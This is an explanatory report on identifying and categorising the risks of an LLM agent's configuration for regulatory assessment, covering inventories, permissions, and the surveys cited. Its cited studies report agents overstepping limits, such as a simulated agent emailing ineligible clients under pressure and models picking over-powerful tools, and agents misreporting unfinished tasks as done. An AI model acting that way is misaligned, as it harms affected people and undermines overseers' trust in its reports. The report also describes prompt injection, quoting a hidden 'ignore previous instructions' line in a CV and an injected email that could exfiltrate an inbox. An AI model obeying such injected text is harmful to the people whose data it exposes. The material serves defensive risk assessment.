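# Identifying and Categorising the Risks of an LLM Agent's Configuration for Regulatory Assessment

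## What an agent's configuration is, and what a regulatory risk assessment asks of it

An LLM agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) plans a task and carries it out over several steps by calling other software. An LLM is a neural network that generates text by predicting one small piece after another. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent using the same model can look up the order, issue the refund and email the customer. Organisations use agents to write and deploy code, process invoices and draft compliance documents. Regulators and auditors ask what can go wrong in such a deployment, how likely and how serious it is, and what the organisation has done about it.

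The result of a regulatory risk assessment depends only partly on the agent's model. It also depends on the rest of the agent's configuration, which consists of its instructions, memory, tools, permissions, controls and links to other agents, together with the deployment context (the domain, purpose, users, data and affected people).

### The parts of an agent

Most agents run in a loop. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, in which the model writes a plan, the surrounding software turns the next step into an action, and the model receives the result and plans again. Reid and colleagues use "plan" to mean output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it, without implying human-like thought. The loop separates an agent from a fixed workflow, in which a programmer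 has chained the steps together in advance.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) divides an agent into eight components in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The first is the model, which interprets requests and generates responses. The instructions define the agent's role and limits in ordinary language. Memory is stored information that the model can draw on, sometimes from earlier sessions. Planning and reasoning is the model's ability to output a series of steps. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager whose agent emails quarterly performance updates to clients. Such an agent might plan to find the eligible clients, look up their returns, then draft and send the emails.

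Tools are the functions through which the agent reads from other systems or acts on them. Voroshilov's agent has six: contact search, two kinds of portfolio lookup, document listing, document retrieval and email dispatch. Protocols are standard ways for agents to communicate with tools and with other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and a single connection can let an agent take several kinds of action. For example, the MCP server for GitHub, a code-hosting service, lets an agent read proposed changes and commit its own code (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*).

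The last two components are controls and logging. Controls include access restrictions, automatic guardrails that check behaviour, and requirements for human approval. Logging records what the agent did. IMDA added both to its list of core components in the May 2026 version, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The addition makes sense for an assessor because two agents with the same model and tools but different approval rules carry different risks.

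People easily confuse permissions with instructions. A permission is what the agent can technically do through a tool or account, whatever its instructions say. For example, if an agent's instructions forbid emailing anyone but clients, but its email tool accepts any address, the agent has permission to email anyone. IMDA therefore recommends access controls that block a tool call, rather than prompts that ask the agent not to make it.

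### Action-space and autonomy

Action-space and autonomy summarise much of what a configuration allows. Action-space is the range of actions the agent's tools and permissions make possible. Autonomy is how far the agent decides how to pursue a goal without human approval. IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software-engineering agent.

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
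|---|---|---|
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose problems; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Independently browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes |
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and modifies files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |

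All four agents could run on the same model. The top-left agent works without supervision, but even its worst mistake leaves the code unchanged. The bottom-right agent can damage the code, but only after a person has approved the step or through a procedure that somebody wrote beforehand.

The World Economic Forum uses "authority" for what IMDA calls action-space, and Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use "agency", which also covers the information the agent can see. IMDA gives "capability" as another name for action-space, while *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses it for how well an agent performs on benchmarks. It is more useful to reserve "capability" for a kind of action that the agent can carry out by itself, such as running code or making payments. Capability in this sense is distinct from skill, or technical ability, which *Separating Capability from Permission*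 (2026) treats as informing but not determining the autonomy an organisation allows.

Usage data suggest that an agent's independence and the consequences of its actions can vary separately. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy. Automated system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for a user averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are a model's estimates of single calls from one provider's customers, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, but they are still evidence against treating an agent as risky simply because it works alone.

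Safin and Balta accept the two axes but argue that regulated organisations cannot choose a position on one without considering the other. The more an agent does without a person, the fewer chances anyone has to correct it, so an organisation can responsibly give it only a narrower range of actions. For example, their "supertool" can make costly, irreversible changes, but a human triggers every step. Their "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation and posts briefings all day, but has read-only access to its sources. The curves they draw for this trade-off are a sketch and are not based on measurements. The argument is still sound, and it is compatible with treating the dimensions as separate. An assessor should record them separately and judge them together. Safin and Balta also point out that human approval changes the agent's autonomy but does not make a payment reversible.

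### One model, different risks

If an organisation gives the read-only diagnostic agent permission to write and deploy code, the model does not change, but a wrong diagnosis that would previously have affected only a report can now cause a fault in a live product. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) says that the same underlying agent can have different risk profiles depending on its tools, memory and checkpoints, and that teams should therefore specify the architecture before they settle the risk classification.

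Even a list of tools may be too coarse. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk tiers to individual tool calls and finds that one tool can fall into several. The risk depends on how far the permission reaches, so a narrow, filtered read belongs in the lowest tier, while a bulk export through the same function can belong near the top.

Voroshilov's simulation tests how much configuration matters. The firm's database held 415 invented contacts, of whom 14 were eligible for the update in the version used for the main comparison. They were existing clients, classed as professional investors, who had consented to marketing. A simulated manager then sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people, though none of the messages gave permission to go beyond the eligible group. When the instructions stated the three conditions, the agent contacted ineligible people in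 4 of 15 runs. When the instructions said only that it "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting", it did so in 13 of 15, and in the largest run it emailed 220 people. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first condition, but that figure comes from a milder test with three messages.)

That comparison varies the instructions, while a further set of runs concerns permissions. Voroshilov kept the vague instructions and added a log and a check that examined each email before it was sent. The agent behaved as badly as before, trying to contact ineligible people between two and twelve times per run, but the check refused every attempt, so nobody received an unlawful email. A complete set of four controls, which also restricted the contact search, likewise reduced the number of unlawful emails to zero. The paper describes each control as sufficient by itself, but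 none of its reported conditions tests the search restriction alone, so the data do not fully support that claim.

The study is also limited to one fictional firm and one task, with only two runs on a second model. Its single author scored the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. The study does not show how often real agents breach the law, but it does show that evaluating the model by itself would have missed the difference between 4 breaches and 13.

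### The vocabulary of risk

Risk depends on the likelihood of a bad outcome and the severity of its impact. An agent that executes payments may make fewer mistakes than one that summarises internal meetings but do far more damage. IMDA lists factors that raise or lower likelihood and impact, such as access to sensitive data and the reversibility of actions.

The asset manager's agent illustrates the remaining terms. A failure mode is a way something goes wrong, such as the agent dropping the consent filter from its search because a manager wants bigger numbers. The hazard is the harmful result, in this case marketing emails to people who never consented, which is an offence in Hong Kong with a maximum penalty of three years in prison. (Safety engineers often use "hazard" for the source of a danger, but this report follows Khoo and colleagues in using it for the outcome.) A control is a measure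 that makes a failure less likely or less harmful, such as a contact search that returns only consenting clients.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. When a clearly stated purpose was the only control, the residual risk was the 4 runs in 15 that still went wrong. A risk register is a list of risks that the organisation maintains, with the source and controls for each. One entry might read: "Agent emails people without consent; source: contact search and email dispatch; control: search limited to consenting clients."

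Prompt injection is the failure mode most particular to systems built on language models. It occurs when text in material the agent reads makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to ignore previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may follow it.

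Prompt injection works because a language model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into ordinary form fields. Programmers can fix that one because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. David C thinks it likely that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, and advises organisations to treat it as a residual risk and limit what a successful attack can achieve. In the worst case, the attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do. A model that only scores CVs might grant one undeserved interview. If it can also search the applicant database and send email, the same hidden line could leak every applicant's personal details. A risk register entry for prompt injection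 is therefore incomplete until it lists the tools an attacker could use.

### Identifying, categorising and assessing

Organisations often use "risk assessment" for three different tasks. One is identifying risks, which means asking what could happen with this particular configuration. This produces a list of failure modes and the hazards they could lead to, mainly for the engineers and security staff who can still change the design.

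Categorising means sorting that list, or sorting whole agents, into groups. It produces a labelled register or a set of tiers, which a central governance team uses to compare agents and decide which to examine first. The right categories depend on their use. IMDA sorts by type of bad outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. The EU AI Act instead uses legal tiers that run from minimal to unacceptable risk, as *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes. An organisation cannot work out the legal tier from the type of outcome, or the reverse, because a tier such as "high-risk" determines which duties apply even if nothing goes wrong.

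A risk category can help decide which agents to review first, but it does not settle the assessment. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed format for documenting agents, places 7 of 13 sample agents in its quadrant for high autonomy and high tool risk, and treats the placement as a reason to review them sooner. Category labels also need a specific description of the risk. In a sample register from *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a healthcare agent that runs code to check drug interactions carries the label "Safety / Security". A reviewer learns little from that label and far more from the accompanying scenario, in which malicious input leads the agent to report a dangerous combination of drugs as safe.

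Assessing risks for a regulator or auditor means judging, with evidence, whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the organisation has met its legal duties. Reid and colleagues, who follow the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, leave acceptability out of their guidance because it depends heavily on the particular deployment. The assessment should produce a record that an outsider can check, covering the configuration, the applicable rules, the controls, the evidence that those controls work, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. Several groups have to contribute. The World Economic Forum proposes that developers describe the system, the team deploying it define its purpose and limits, and risk and compliance staff review and approve the result.

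Confusing these tasks can cause a firm to miss its main risk. For high-risk uses, Hong Kong's securities regulator requires firms to have a person review AI output before it reaches the user. In Voroshilov's simulation, every email was accurate and well written, so a reviewer reading them one by one would have found nothing wrong, but the breach was in who received them. A firm could meet the review requirement and still miss this risk because nobody had first asked what could go wrong with the recipient list.

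### The order of the process

The assessment has five steps: inventory, derivation of risks, scoring, legal classification and record. The assessor first describes in writing the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For the asset manager, this inventory would show that the contact search covers all 415 people, including some who had only registered for an event, and that the email tool does not limit who receives a message. From these facts the assessor derives specific risks, such as unlawful marketing, then estimates the likelihood and impact of each to decide which need treatment. The assessor next matches the deployment and its risks to the categories and duties in the applicable law, and finally records the reasoning and evidence.

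Each step relies on the one before it, so a team that scores risks before it has an inventory is guessing about the agent. The exception is a quick check for prohibited uses, which should come first because there is little point in scoring an agent that the organisation cannot lawfully deploy. IMDA advises organisations to return to the earlier stages when monitoring detects an anomaly, and they should do the same when the configuration changes. If the asset manager connects its agent to a new mailing service, the old inventory is wrong, and every score based on it may be wrong too.

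## Why many teams have no structured way to categorise agent risks

Many organisations run agents without working through the five steps of a risk assessment. The share is hard to estimate because surveyors have asked only about parts of the process, such as whether a company keeps an inventory or could pass an audit. The answers are better evidence that many organisations do this than that most do.

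### What the surveys found

The most useful figures come from regulators, who have no software to sell. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) draws on responses that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority gathered from 196 financial firms, 105 of which completed the full survey, including detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. The figures are self-reported, and those on governance concern AI in general. Even so, many firms in a closely supervised industry had rules for AI but did not regularly check the systems those rules cover.

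The main source on agent inventories is a survey of 285 IT and security professionals, conducted in September and October 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance stressed that 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry of their agents. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) also reports that another 32% had a registry that was not real-time, 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Just over half therefore had some kind of inventory, and a registry does not need to be real-time for a risk assessment if somebody updates it whenever a configuration changes. In the same survey, 84% of respondents doubted that they could pass an audit of agent behaviour or access controls, though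 nobody audited them to check.

An inventory can also be wrong. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed another 418 professionals, with funding from Token Security, which sells security software for agents. Of these, 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, yet 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. These discoveries show that the earlier records were incomplete, but they do not support the Alliance's headline that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents now, because an organisation that has found an agent knows about it.

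Broader polls provide less evidence. In Deloitte's *AI agents scaling faster*, 21% of 3,235 business and IT leaders said their organisation had a mature governance model for agentic AI. Deloitte sells consulting, and a company with a basic but workable method could answer no because it didn't consider the method mature. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they had authority to do. A poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, covered AI in general and found that 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting a system down.

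The vendors' surveys all support the same conclusion, which is expected because each sponsor sells a remedy, but the regulators' figures support it too. None of these figures measures how many organisations assess an agent's risks before deploying it, so the claim that most teams lack a structured method is plausible but has not been measured.

### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent needs facts from the developer before it can assess the risks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields for each that the researchers tried to fill in from public material and correspondence with developers. Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields. Enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build their own agents,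 had the largest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a developer's published safety report) for the agent itself. A card for the underlying model does not cover the tools and permissions that a product adds.

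A blank entry means the researchers found no public information, but the developer may still have run tests or may share results privately with large customers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The index also stops at the end of 2025 and leaves out agents built for a single domain. The index is still good evidence that a typical buyer could not have assessed these products from published documents.

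### Rules without a procedure

The EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out principles for managing risk. Khoo and colleagues object that neither covers the specific technical measures for identifying and assessing a system's risks. This is slightly unfair to the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). But that duty does not come with a method for working out that giving an agent a contact search and an email tool could lead to the offence of unlawful marketing.

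Some of the Act's requirements are also hard to apply to agents. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy presupposes a standard for what counts as correct. Their example is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so no single allocation is correct.

Banks describe the same difficulty. UK Finance, their trade body, told British regulators in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) that principles such as "AI must be explainable and fair" are reasonable but difficult to put into practice without examples or templates. It added that "agentic AI" has no agreed definition, so firms struggle to classify the risk consistently or discuss it with auditors. Members of Parliament similarly found in January 2026 that firms had "little practical clarity", according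 to Maddock-Jones in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reports that US regulators had signalled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical.

This cause is weakening. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for US state bank regulators had published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms that develop or deploy agents.

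### Taxonomies that do not line up

A team that looks beyond the law will find many published lists, but the kind of thing listed varies between them. The table applies four kinds of list to the unlawful marketing emails in Voroshilov's simulation.

| Unit | Typical entries | How a team might record the unlawful emails |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Fairness, transparency, accountability | A failure of accountability |
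| Threats | Data poisoning, impersonation of an agent | Perhaps not at all, since nobody attacked the agent |
| Dimensions | Decision authority, process autonomy, accountability | Too much autonomy for the accountability in place |
| Capabilities | Official communication, business transactions, code execution | Agent failure in official communication |

The threat lists come from security frameworks such as MAESTRO and OWASP's guidance, and the list of capabilities comes from Khoo and colleagues. Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed the three dimensions, and they would add controls when a system crosses a threshold on one of them. Khoo and colleagues object that the dimensions are hard to quantify and the thresholds hard to calibrate. They are promoting a rival framework, but their objection is fair because accountability has no obvious unit of measurement.

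The lists cannot easily be converted into one another. Prompt injection is one entry in a list of threats, but it can affect nearly every capability an agent has, and a single capability such as sending email is open to many threats as well as ordinary mistakes. If one department records threats and another records capabilities, a central governance team cannot merge the two registers or tell which department has more risk. A team that uses only one list may also assume it is complete. For example, the asset manager could have used a list of threats to prepare for hackers and still broken marketing law.

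### Skills and tests

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, part by part, how an attacker could misuse a system. Khoo and colleagues consider it highly complex, especially for developers with no cybersecurity training, though they don't measure how many developers lack that training. Ordinary programming experience doesn't teach the developer of a CV-scoring tool, for example, to treat a job application as a possible attack.

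A team can run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, without knowing what risks to look for. Khoo and colleagues point out that benchmarks do not help developers find the full range of risks in their own application. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether a model will carry out harmful multi-step tasks such as fraud, and ToolEmu tests how safely a model uses tools. The asset manager's agent could have refused every fraudulent request in a benchmark and still emailed the wrong clients, because the test's designers knew nothing about the firm's consent records. Benchmarks are useful once a team has a list of risks and wants to know how likely some of them are.

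### Divided responsibility and untracked agents

Several companies usually contribute to one agent. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it and the deployer that uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. Deployers know the setting but have less technical expertise and depend on what the providers tell them.

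In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, one of the products in the index, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the business customer fills in templates, sets the agent's permissions and decides what triggers it. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot foresee every use and that the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves. Each company can therefore assess its own part properly without anyone assessing the finished agent.

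Financial firms often rely on what suppliers tell them about their AI systems. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems like these in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying a Financial Times report. UK Finance says that some vendors may be unwilling to provide enough documentation for a bank to show that it has complied with its rules.

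Agents also multiply without central management. In the survey that Token Security paid for, unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on LLM platforms (47%), but 40% of respondents named ordinary business software with built-in automation. A central team that reviews only formal AI projects would miss many of these. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which another vendor, Zenity, commissioned, also found that most organisations use several agent platforms across several departments.

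Osterman Research surveyed 750 people for *The State of AI 2026* (2026) on behalf of AvePoint, which sells data-governance software. Respondents estimated that agents took part in 39.1% of work processes, up from 26.6% a year earlier, and 21.1% could not tell whether employees were building agents with unapproved tools, as SecurityBuzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* reports. Only 21% of respondents in the Token survey had a formal process for retiring agents, so old ones add to the total and may keep their permissions long after their owners have forgotten them.

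In *ARCvisor*, a paper on their tool for automating risk assessments, Foo, Khoo and Lee write that teams in these conditions rely on improvised spreadsheets, manual audits or undocumented internal processes for compliance. The three work on AI governance in Singapore. Their claim is an observation with no survey behind it, and they are offering a replacement for the spreadsheets. They also wrote the paper by Khoo and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Their description is still believable, and a spreadsheet is acceptable if somebody keeps it current and the next reviewer can follow it.

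### Whether existing processes already cover the risks

UK Finance argues that existing law and regulation apply whatever the technology and already provide a strong foundation, and that agentic AI does not in principle need different treatment. Its members have an interest in avoiding new rules, but they also have long experience of assessing risky systems, and their existing processes would have caught much of what went wrong at the simulated asset manager. Data-protection reviewers would ask whose details the agent uses and whether those people consented, and so would find the unrestricted contact search. Security reviewers would ask why the email tool accepts any address. Model-risk management, the process by which banks validate models before relying on them, would require evidence that the agent performs as intended, even if the bank had bought it from a vendor.

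Each process has a weakness when the system is an agent. Data-protection staff approve a stated purpose in advance, but an agent can choose which data to use mid-task, and UK Finance says it is unclear how the rules on consent and purpose apply when it does. Security controls usually test whether an account has permission to do something, and the asset manager's agent had permission to send every one of its emails. An employee with the same access would be unlikely to make the same mistake on such a scale, yet many companies extend employee controls to agents. In the Strata survey, 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords for agents.

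Model-risk teams have a growing queue of models to review, because British rules cover every model that informs business decisions and generative AI has greatly increased their number. UK Finance adds that agents' outputs are often subjective and hard to score, which makes it difficult to define good performance.

The three reviews also tend to happen separately. The data-protection team may approve the contact database and the security team may approve the email account, while nobody considers what an agent could do with both. A firm can keep all three processes as long as the teams work from the same description of the agent.

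## Taking an inventory of tools, permissions and context

The inventory gives those teams the common description they need. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the foundational compliance task for a company that provides agents in the EU is compiling an exhaustive inventory, not classifying the agent's architecture.

The main reason for taking an inventory is that most agents have much the same architecture, so a lawyer can learn very little from the architecture alone. An agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes can run on identical software, yet the CV screener is subject to far heavier legal duties. Those duties depend on the data each agent processes, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it affects. The inventory has to be exhaustive because any single action can make another law apply. If a team forgets that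 its customer-service agent can also post on a public forum, nobody will check the rules for online platforms.

An inventory can be exhaustive even for a system that chooses its own steps, because it lists tools and permissions, not paths. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps has up to *k*ⁿ possible paths, so 20 tools and five steps give 3.2 million, but the inventory for that agent needs entries for only 20 tools. The paper's argument for an inventory is a legal one, and it offers no evidence that organisations with fuller inventories have fewer incidents. Still, every later step of the assessment depends on the inventory. Deployers need one as much as providers do, since they often set the permissions.

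### The fields of a usable inventory

Most of the fields below come from *AgentRiskBOM*. The row for affected people follows Nannini and colleagues. The row for limits addresses a risk IMDA describes, in which an agent overwhelms an outside system with requests. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens an agent presents to another system, and scopes are the actions a credential allows.

| Field | Risk question it answers |
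|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the agent do anything beyond the job the organisation approved? |
| Model and version | Do earlier test results and known weaknesses apply to this agent? |
| Instructions | What should the agent do and avoid, and who can change that text? |
| Memory | What could the agent reveal or misuse from earlier sessions? |
| Each tool and its owner | What can the agent act on, and who can repair or withdraw the tool? |
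| Read or write access | Can a mistake change anything, or only expose information? |
| Credentials and scopes | What would the connected systems let the agent do if it tried? |
| Data reached | Whose information could leak, and how sensitive is it? |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the action? |
| Spending and rate limits | How much damage could the agent do before something stops it? |
| Approval points | Which actions can go wrong before a person sees them? |
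| Other agents called | What can the agent get done indirectly? |
| Users | Who can give the agent instructions? |
| Affected people | Who could suffer harm without ever using the agent? |

Some of these fields need an entry for each action, because one tool can do several things. A single entry for the GitHub server described earlier would hide the difference between reading proposed changes and committing code. Reversibility also varies by action. IMDA's example is that an agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but an email to an outsider is gone. Even a change that the software can undo may be hard to reverse once it has created a contract or a sale. (The next step of the assessment groups these actions into capabilities, which makes a long list manageable.)

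Affected people are easy to miss because they don't appear in any list of users. The asset manager's agent, for example, can affect everyone in its contact database. Nannini and colleagues add that someone who receives an agent's email may not know that an AI system sent it.

*AgentRiskBOM* lets a team mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another document. These labels are worth copying because a blank under "memory" could mean that the agent has none or that nobody checked, and only the second is a problem. An "unknown" under credentials should delay approval until somebody resolves it.

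### Declared and effective permissions

The credentials field takes the most work to complete, because an agent can often do more than its documentation suggests. Its declared permissions are the ones a developer or a tool's description lists, while its effective permissions cover any action the connected systems would accept from it.

Suppose a company gives an agent a tool called "read messages" to summarise a support inbox in Gmail. The tool connects through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use another service on someone's behalf without learning their password. The user approves certain permissions, called scopes, and the tool receives a digital token that works for those scopes. According to Google's published descriptions, the read-only scope allows viewing messages and settings, a broader one adds writing and sending, and the broadest also allows permanent deletion. The developer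 here requested the broadest scope, so after checking the token, an assessor would change the inventory entry to show that the tool can also write, send and permanently delete messages.

| Field | Developer's description | After checking the token |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the support inbox | Summarise the support inbox |
| Allowed actions | Read messages | Read, write, send and permanently delete messages |
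| Data reached | Recent support messages | All email in the account |
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | Nobody can recall a sent email or restore a permanently deleted one |
| Approval points | None needed | None, although the token allows sending |
| Affected people | Customers who wrote in | Anyone with an email address |
| Next step | None | Replace the token with a read-only one |

How easily the agent can use the extra permissions depends on which functions the tool offers. If the tool can only read messages, the agent cannot send them through it. But an agent that can run code could find the token in a file and use it to send messages without the tool, and a later version of the tool could add a send function without anyone approving new access. If the tool can already send and delete messages, a prompt injection in a customer's message could make the agent forward the inbox to an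 outsider and delete the originals.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, lists email summarisers that can send or delete email as a common example of excessive permission. Nannini and colleagues give a similar case, in which the connection itself should allow only reading. Google advises developers to request the broadest Gmail scope only if their app must delete mail immediately and permanently. Even the read-only scope gives a summariser more access than it needs, because it opens the whole mailbox.

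Ordinary software also often has more permissions than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. It also cites a vendor's study in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions. *OAuthHub* (2026) tested 11 apps that connect to Google accounts. One, the teaching platform Canvas, requested full access to Google Drive but only read files that users chose to submit.

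Spare permissions are less likely to go unused when an agent holds them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools and found that most sometimes picked a more powerful one than the task required. They did this much more often after a tool had failed. The rate was below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Newer models may do better still, but the permission remains in place whichever model the team installs next.

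#### Why the two come apart

Many agents run with a person's access permissions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, points out that an MCP server running on an employee's computer has the permissions of that employee's account. If a finance director installs a file-search tool for one project folder, the tool may also be able to open the payroll files.

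An agent can also have more access than the person instructing it. If a junior employee asks an HR agent for a colleague's salary, the payroll system receives the agent's valid credential and may return the answer. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) argues that the system must therefore check whether the right person authorised the particular action, as well as checking the agent's credential. The inventory should therefore record who can instruct the agent as well as what it can reach. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

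Scopes can be broader than they look. A wildcard scope grants every action of some kind, such as everything a service can do with files, so the assessor has to list those actions. Other scopes include narrower ones, which MCP requires servers to take into account, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). An assessor who searches a list of scopes for the word "delete" can therefore miss a permission to delete. The lists can also be long. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) counted more than 300 distinct permissions across 1,069 apps for Microsoft 365. Microsoft makes the job easier by publishing a privilege level for almost every permission in Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365.

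A fixed list of tools can go out of date while the agent is running. Agents fetch the list of available tools from their connected MCP servers, so a server's operator can add a tool without changing the agent. *AgentBound* (2025) contrasts MCP with Android, which enforces the permissions an app declares. MCP defines how components communicate but leaves enforcement to others. Nannini and colleagues warn that if the agent can find new servers by itself, the assessment may describe an outdated catalogue. The practical solution is to approve particular servers and tools and block the rest until someone has added them to the inventory.

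Delegation has a similar effect, because a read-only agent that can call a payments agent can in effect make payments. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents may have their own credentials, memory and hidden instructions. Each agent should pass on less authority than it has, but somebody has to check that it does. The inventory should follow each chain of delegation to the last tool and record the permissions there.

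Computer-use tools, which let an agent click and type like a person, have no list of actions to record. IMDA describes such an agent as able to do anything a human could do with a computer and browser. A useful entry describes which accounts the agent is logged into, which websites and programs it can open, and which actions something outside the model blocks. An entry that records only that the agent uses a browser would omit, for example, that the browser is logged into the company's bank.

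### Where the information comes from

No single source can fill in every field. The table compares the four that most organisations could use.

| Source | Good for | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's form | Purpose, users, affected people, approval points | Permissions the developer forgot or never knew about |
| Scan of code and configuration | Installed tools, servers, instructions and model | Permissions set inside a remote service, and agents that run elsewhere |
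| Identity system | Accounts, tokens and their scopes | Tools with no login, keys issued elsewhere, and agents that use an employee's account |
| Logs | What the agent has done, and how often | Permissions it has not used yet |

In the Gmail example, the form would list only reading email, and three months of logs might show nothing else. Both would be accurate, but an assessor who trusted them because they agreed would miss the permission to send and delete email, which is listed in the token's scopes. It therefore makes sense to start with the list of tokens, ask the developer to justify each scope, and then use the logs to find permissions that nobody needs.

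A scan can miss tools that are configured in places it doesn't check. The scanner tested in *Detecting Shadow AI* reads the configuration files in a user's profile but not those inside project folders, so it misses MCP servers that a developer has set up for one project.

Identity systems have a larger gap because many tools bypass them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live remote servers and found that 30% used OAuth and 29% relied on fixed keys or tokens, while many others exposed their tools with no authentication. A company's identity team with a complete list of OAuth tokens could still miss an agent that connects to one of these open servers.

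The record of an agent's actions should come from the system that received its requests, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Logs also often lack detail. *AgentRiskBOM* scored 13 open-source agents on whether someone could reconstruct an incident from their logs and version records. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and document-retrieval agents averaged 21.0. The paper uses its own scoring formula, but averages that low suggest that an assessor shouldn't rely on logs alone.

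### Bills of materials, identities and registries

Software companies already publish bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a product. Several groups want to extend them to agents. *AgentRiskBOM* adds fields for tools, memory, autonomy, approvals and credentials, and refers to existing bills of materials for the rest. Its developers judged that it covers 14 of 16 relevant features, compared with 1 for a software bill of materials and 2 for one designed for machine-learning models. The comparison favours *AgentRiskBOM* because 13 of the 16 features, such as approval gates, are ones the older formats were not designed to record. It still shows that a company cannot use its software bill of materials as an agent inventory.

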